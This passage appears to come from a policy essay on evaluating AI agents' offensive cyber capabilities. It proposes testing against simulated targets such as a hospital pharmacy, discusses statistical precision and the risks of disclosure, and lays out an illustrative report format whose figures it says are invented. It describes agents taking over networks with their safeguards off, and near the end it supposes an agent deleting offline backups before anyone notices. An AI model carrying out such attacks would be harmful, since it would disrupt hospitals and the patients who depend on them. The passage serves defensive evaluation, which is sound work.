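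Evaluators could define a set of targets, such as small hospitals that use the same pharmacy software, and test several that differ in their backups and staffing. They would still learn little about seaports, but a hospital manager could use the results to decide whether to practice with paper forms.

Planning is also slow. The Navy wants at least nine months to plan a single test. AISI went from reporting on Claude Mythos Preview to testing GPT-6.2 Astra in about seven months, with at least five other models in between. If evaluators began planning when a model appeared, newer models would replace it before they finished.

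However, most of the Navy's planning concerns the target, and evaluators could do that work before knowing which model would attack. Once they had built the pharmacy, measured its normal output and trained a pool of staff, they could test each new model as it arrived. Each round would need fresh staff, and the pharmacy would need updates as real hospitals changed their software. This would still be slower than AISI's four days of testing, but weeks seem more realistic than most of a year.

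Getting a precise estimate is a harder problem. Suppose an agent attacks the pharmacy on four days, and the pharmacy loses 5%, 10%, 30% and 45% of its prescriptions. The average is 22.5%, but with so few results and such a wide spread, the true average could plausibly be anything from zero to about 52%. Sixteen days with the same average and spread would narrow this to between 13% and 32%, but everyone involved would have to spend sixteen days on the test.

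Small tests are also easy to misread. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the 28.3% of teams whose attackers gained access and the 15.2% that achieved a complete defense. With only 46 teams, a real difference could easily go unnoticed, so the result doesn't show that attack and defense were equally effective.

Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of runs by pairing each attacked day with a similar normal one, as the Army did with its truck. They could use software in place of staff for most runs and check a few with real staff. They could also concentrate their effort where results are least certain, as an open-source tool from AISI does for AI evaluations in general. Large effects need fewer runs. If the pharmacy closed in all four attacks and never on a normal day, its managers could conclude they had a problem without twelve more runs.

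The last objection is that a detailed report could help attackers. A finding that hospitals stop working within an hour of losing one particular server would show criminals which server to attack, whereas a flag count would be of little use to them. Using an invented hospital for the test reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because many real hospitals use the same software.

Evaluators could publish the size of the loss, the type of organization and the fallbacks that helped, but share the attack path only with hospitals and the software's makers. Outside experts could check the work in private. The Department of War plans a similar system for its cyber weapons, storing test records for authorized reviewers to consult and other testers to reuse. The public would have to trust the reviewers, as it already has to with DOT&E's classified reports. For a civilian hospital, though, evaluators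 could probably publish much more than DOT&E does.

### A proposal for a combined report

Evaluators can report both kinds of score. The format below is a proposal, and all of its numbers are invented. It combines capability scores from many inexpensive runs with mission effects from a few contrasting targets. Each target has six days under attack and six normal days. One target, a pharmacy, fails its mission if it loses more than 20% of its prescriptions.

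| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability, on ranges without staff | The agent takes over the network in 34 of 40 runs, at a median cost of $150 per success |
| Pharmacy whose staff have practiced with paper forms | Loses 9% of its prescriptions on average (from 3% to 16%) and never fails |
| The same pharmacy without paper forms | Loses 48% on average (from 22% to 71%) and fails every time |
| Small manufacturer with offline backups | Loses 15% of its output on average (from 0% to 60%) and misses its delivery date once in six attacks |
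| Assumptions | On the mission days, testers granted the agent administrator control. Its safeguards were off, and the staff knew that an attack was likely |

The first part would let readers compare models and track progress over time. It should use more than one range and more than one token budget because, according to Help Net Security, AISI's researchers have cautioned against treating any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. Forty runs are enough to place the agent's true success rate between about 71% and 93%.

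The two pharmacies differ only in their paper forms, so the gap between 9% and 48% is mostly due to the forms. Including the manufacturer tests whether the agent can also disrupt a very different organization. One attack did most of the damage there, so the range is more informative than the 15% average, and the report should describe that attack.

The capability runs help readers judge how realistic the white card is. An agent that gained administrator control in 34 of 40 runs could plausibly have gained it at the pharmacy, though the pharmacy has defenders and the ranges may not. If it had succeeded in only 2 of 40, the 48% loss would be a rare event. Evaluators therefore shouldn't merge the parts into one number.

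If a skilled human team also stopped the pharmacy every time, the result would mainly show how vulnerable the pharmacy was. The cost per success would still help show whether AI made such attacks cheaper.

Evaluators would repeat the capability runs within days of a new model's release. They would bring the pharmacists back only if the new agent could do something that might change the mission results, such as finding and deleting offline copies of the stock list before anyone noticed.
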